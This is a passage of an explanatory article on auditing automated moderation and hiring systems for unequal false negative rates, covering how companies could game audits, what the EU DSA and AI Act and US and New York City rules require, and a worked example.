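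This worst case assumes a model flexible enough to memorise any pattern of answers and a company that wants the largest possible gap, which is hard to imagine. When Verma and colleagues tried the trick with ordinary models on data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the gaps stayed below the theoretical figures. Larger audits reduced the gaps but didn't remove them. A more believable version is a company that means no harm to group B but switches to a cheaper model and checks it only against the cases from the last audit, leaving the rest of the posts about B unchecked.

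The best protection is to audit decisions the live system has already made. If the auditor draws a random sample of last month's posts after the system has processed them, the company can't prepare its answers.

### What the law asks for

As of late 2026, the law in the European Union and New York City requires some of the figures in the model table, but it seldom requires FNRs by demographic group.

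The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, requiring online services, except small firms, to publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy of automated systems. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" is vague. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since made it more definite. Under its templates, which have applied since July 2025, services report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system. Very large platforms report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language. Anyone can work out the FNR for each language from the recall figures.

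The templates require less reporting on demographic groups. Services should describe "where possible" how error rates vary between groups, in a text box of up to 5,000 characters. The FNR is only one of the example measures they may mention.

Services filling in the templates also report recall "for automatically removed content". Recall calculated from removed posts alone would always be 100%, so a useful figure needs a sample of posts that stayed online. The services must describe their method, so readers can check whether they took such a sample.

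The EU's AI Act covers data rather than published error rates. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against any they find. Recruitment tools count as high-risk, but ordinary moderation filters generally don't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

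The same regulation makes it easier to obtain group labels. Developers of high-risk systems were already allowed to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to find and correct bias. The regulation now allows other developers and organisations that use AI systems to do the same, but doesn't require them to test for bias. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not give other parties access, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

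These conditions protect the people in the data but make audits harder. A company that has deleted its group labels may have to collect them again after the next update, and it may struggle to share them with an outside auditor. Using a separate threshold for each group is also hard to do under these conditions, because it would require the sensitive data for as long as the system was in use.

In the United States, a hiring practice that seems neutral can be illegal if it puts one group at a disadvantage without a business need. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been under presidential orders not to enforce this rule, but the statutes and court precedents behind it still stand. New York City also requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited every year. Those audits compare the share of applicants a tool selects from each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity,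 but don't measure how many suitable applicants it passes over.

A tool can do perfectly on such an audit and still have very unequal FNRs. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 200 in each group are suitable. The tool selects 200 people from each group, including 180 of the suitable applicants from A and only 120 from B. Both selection rates are 20%, but the tool has rejected 10% of A's suitable applicants and 40% of B's.
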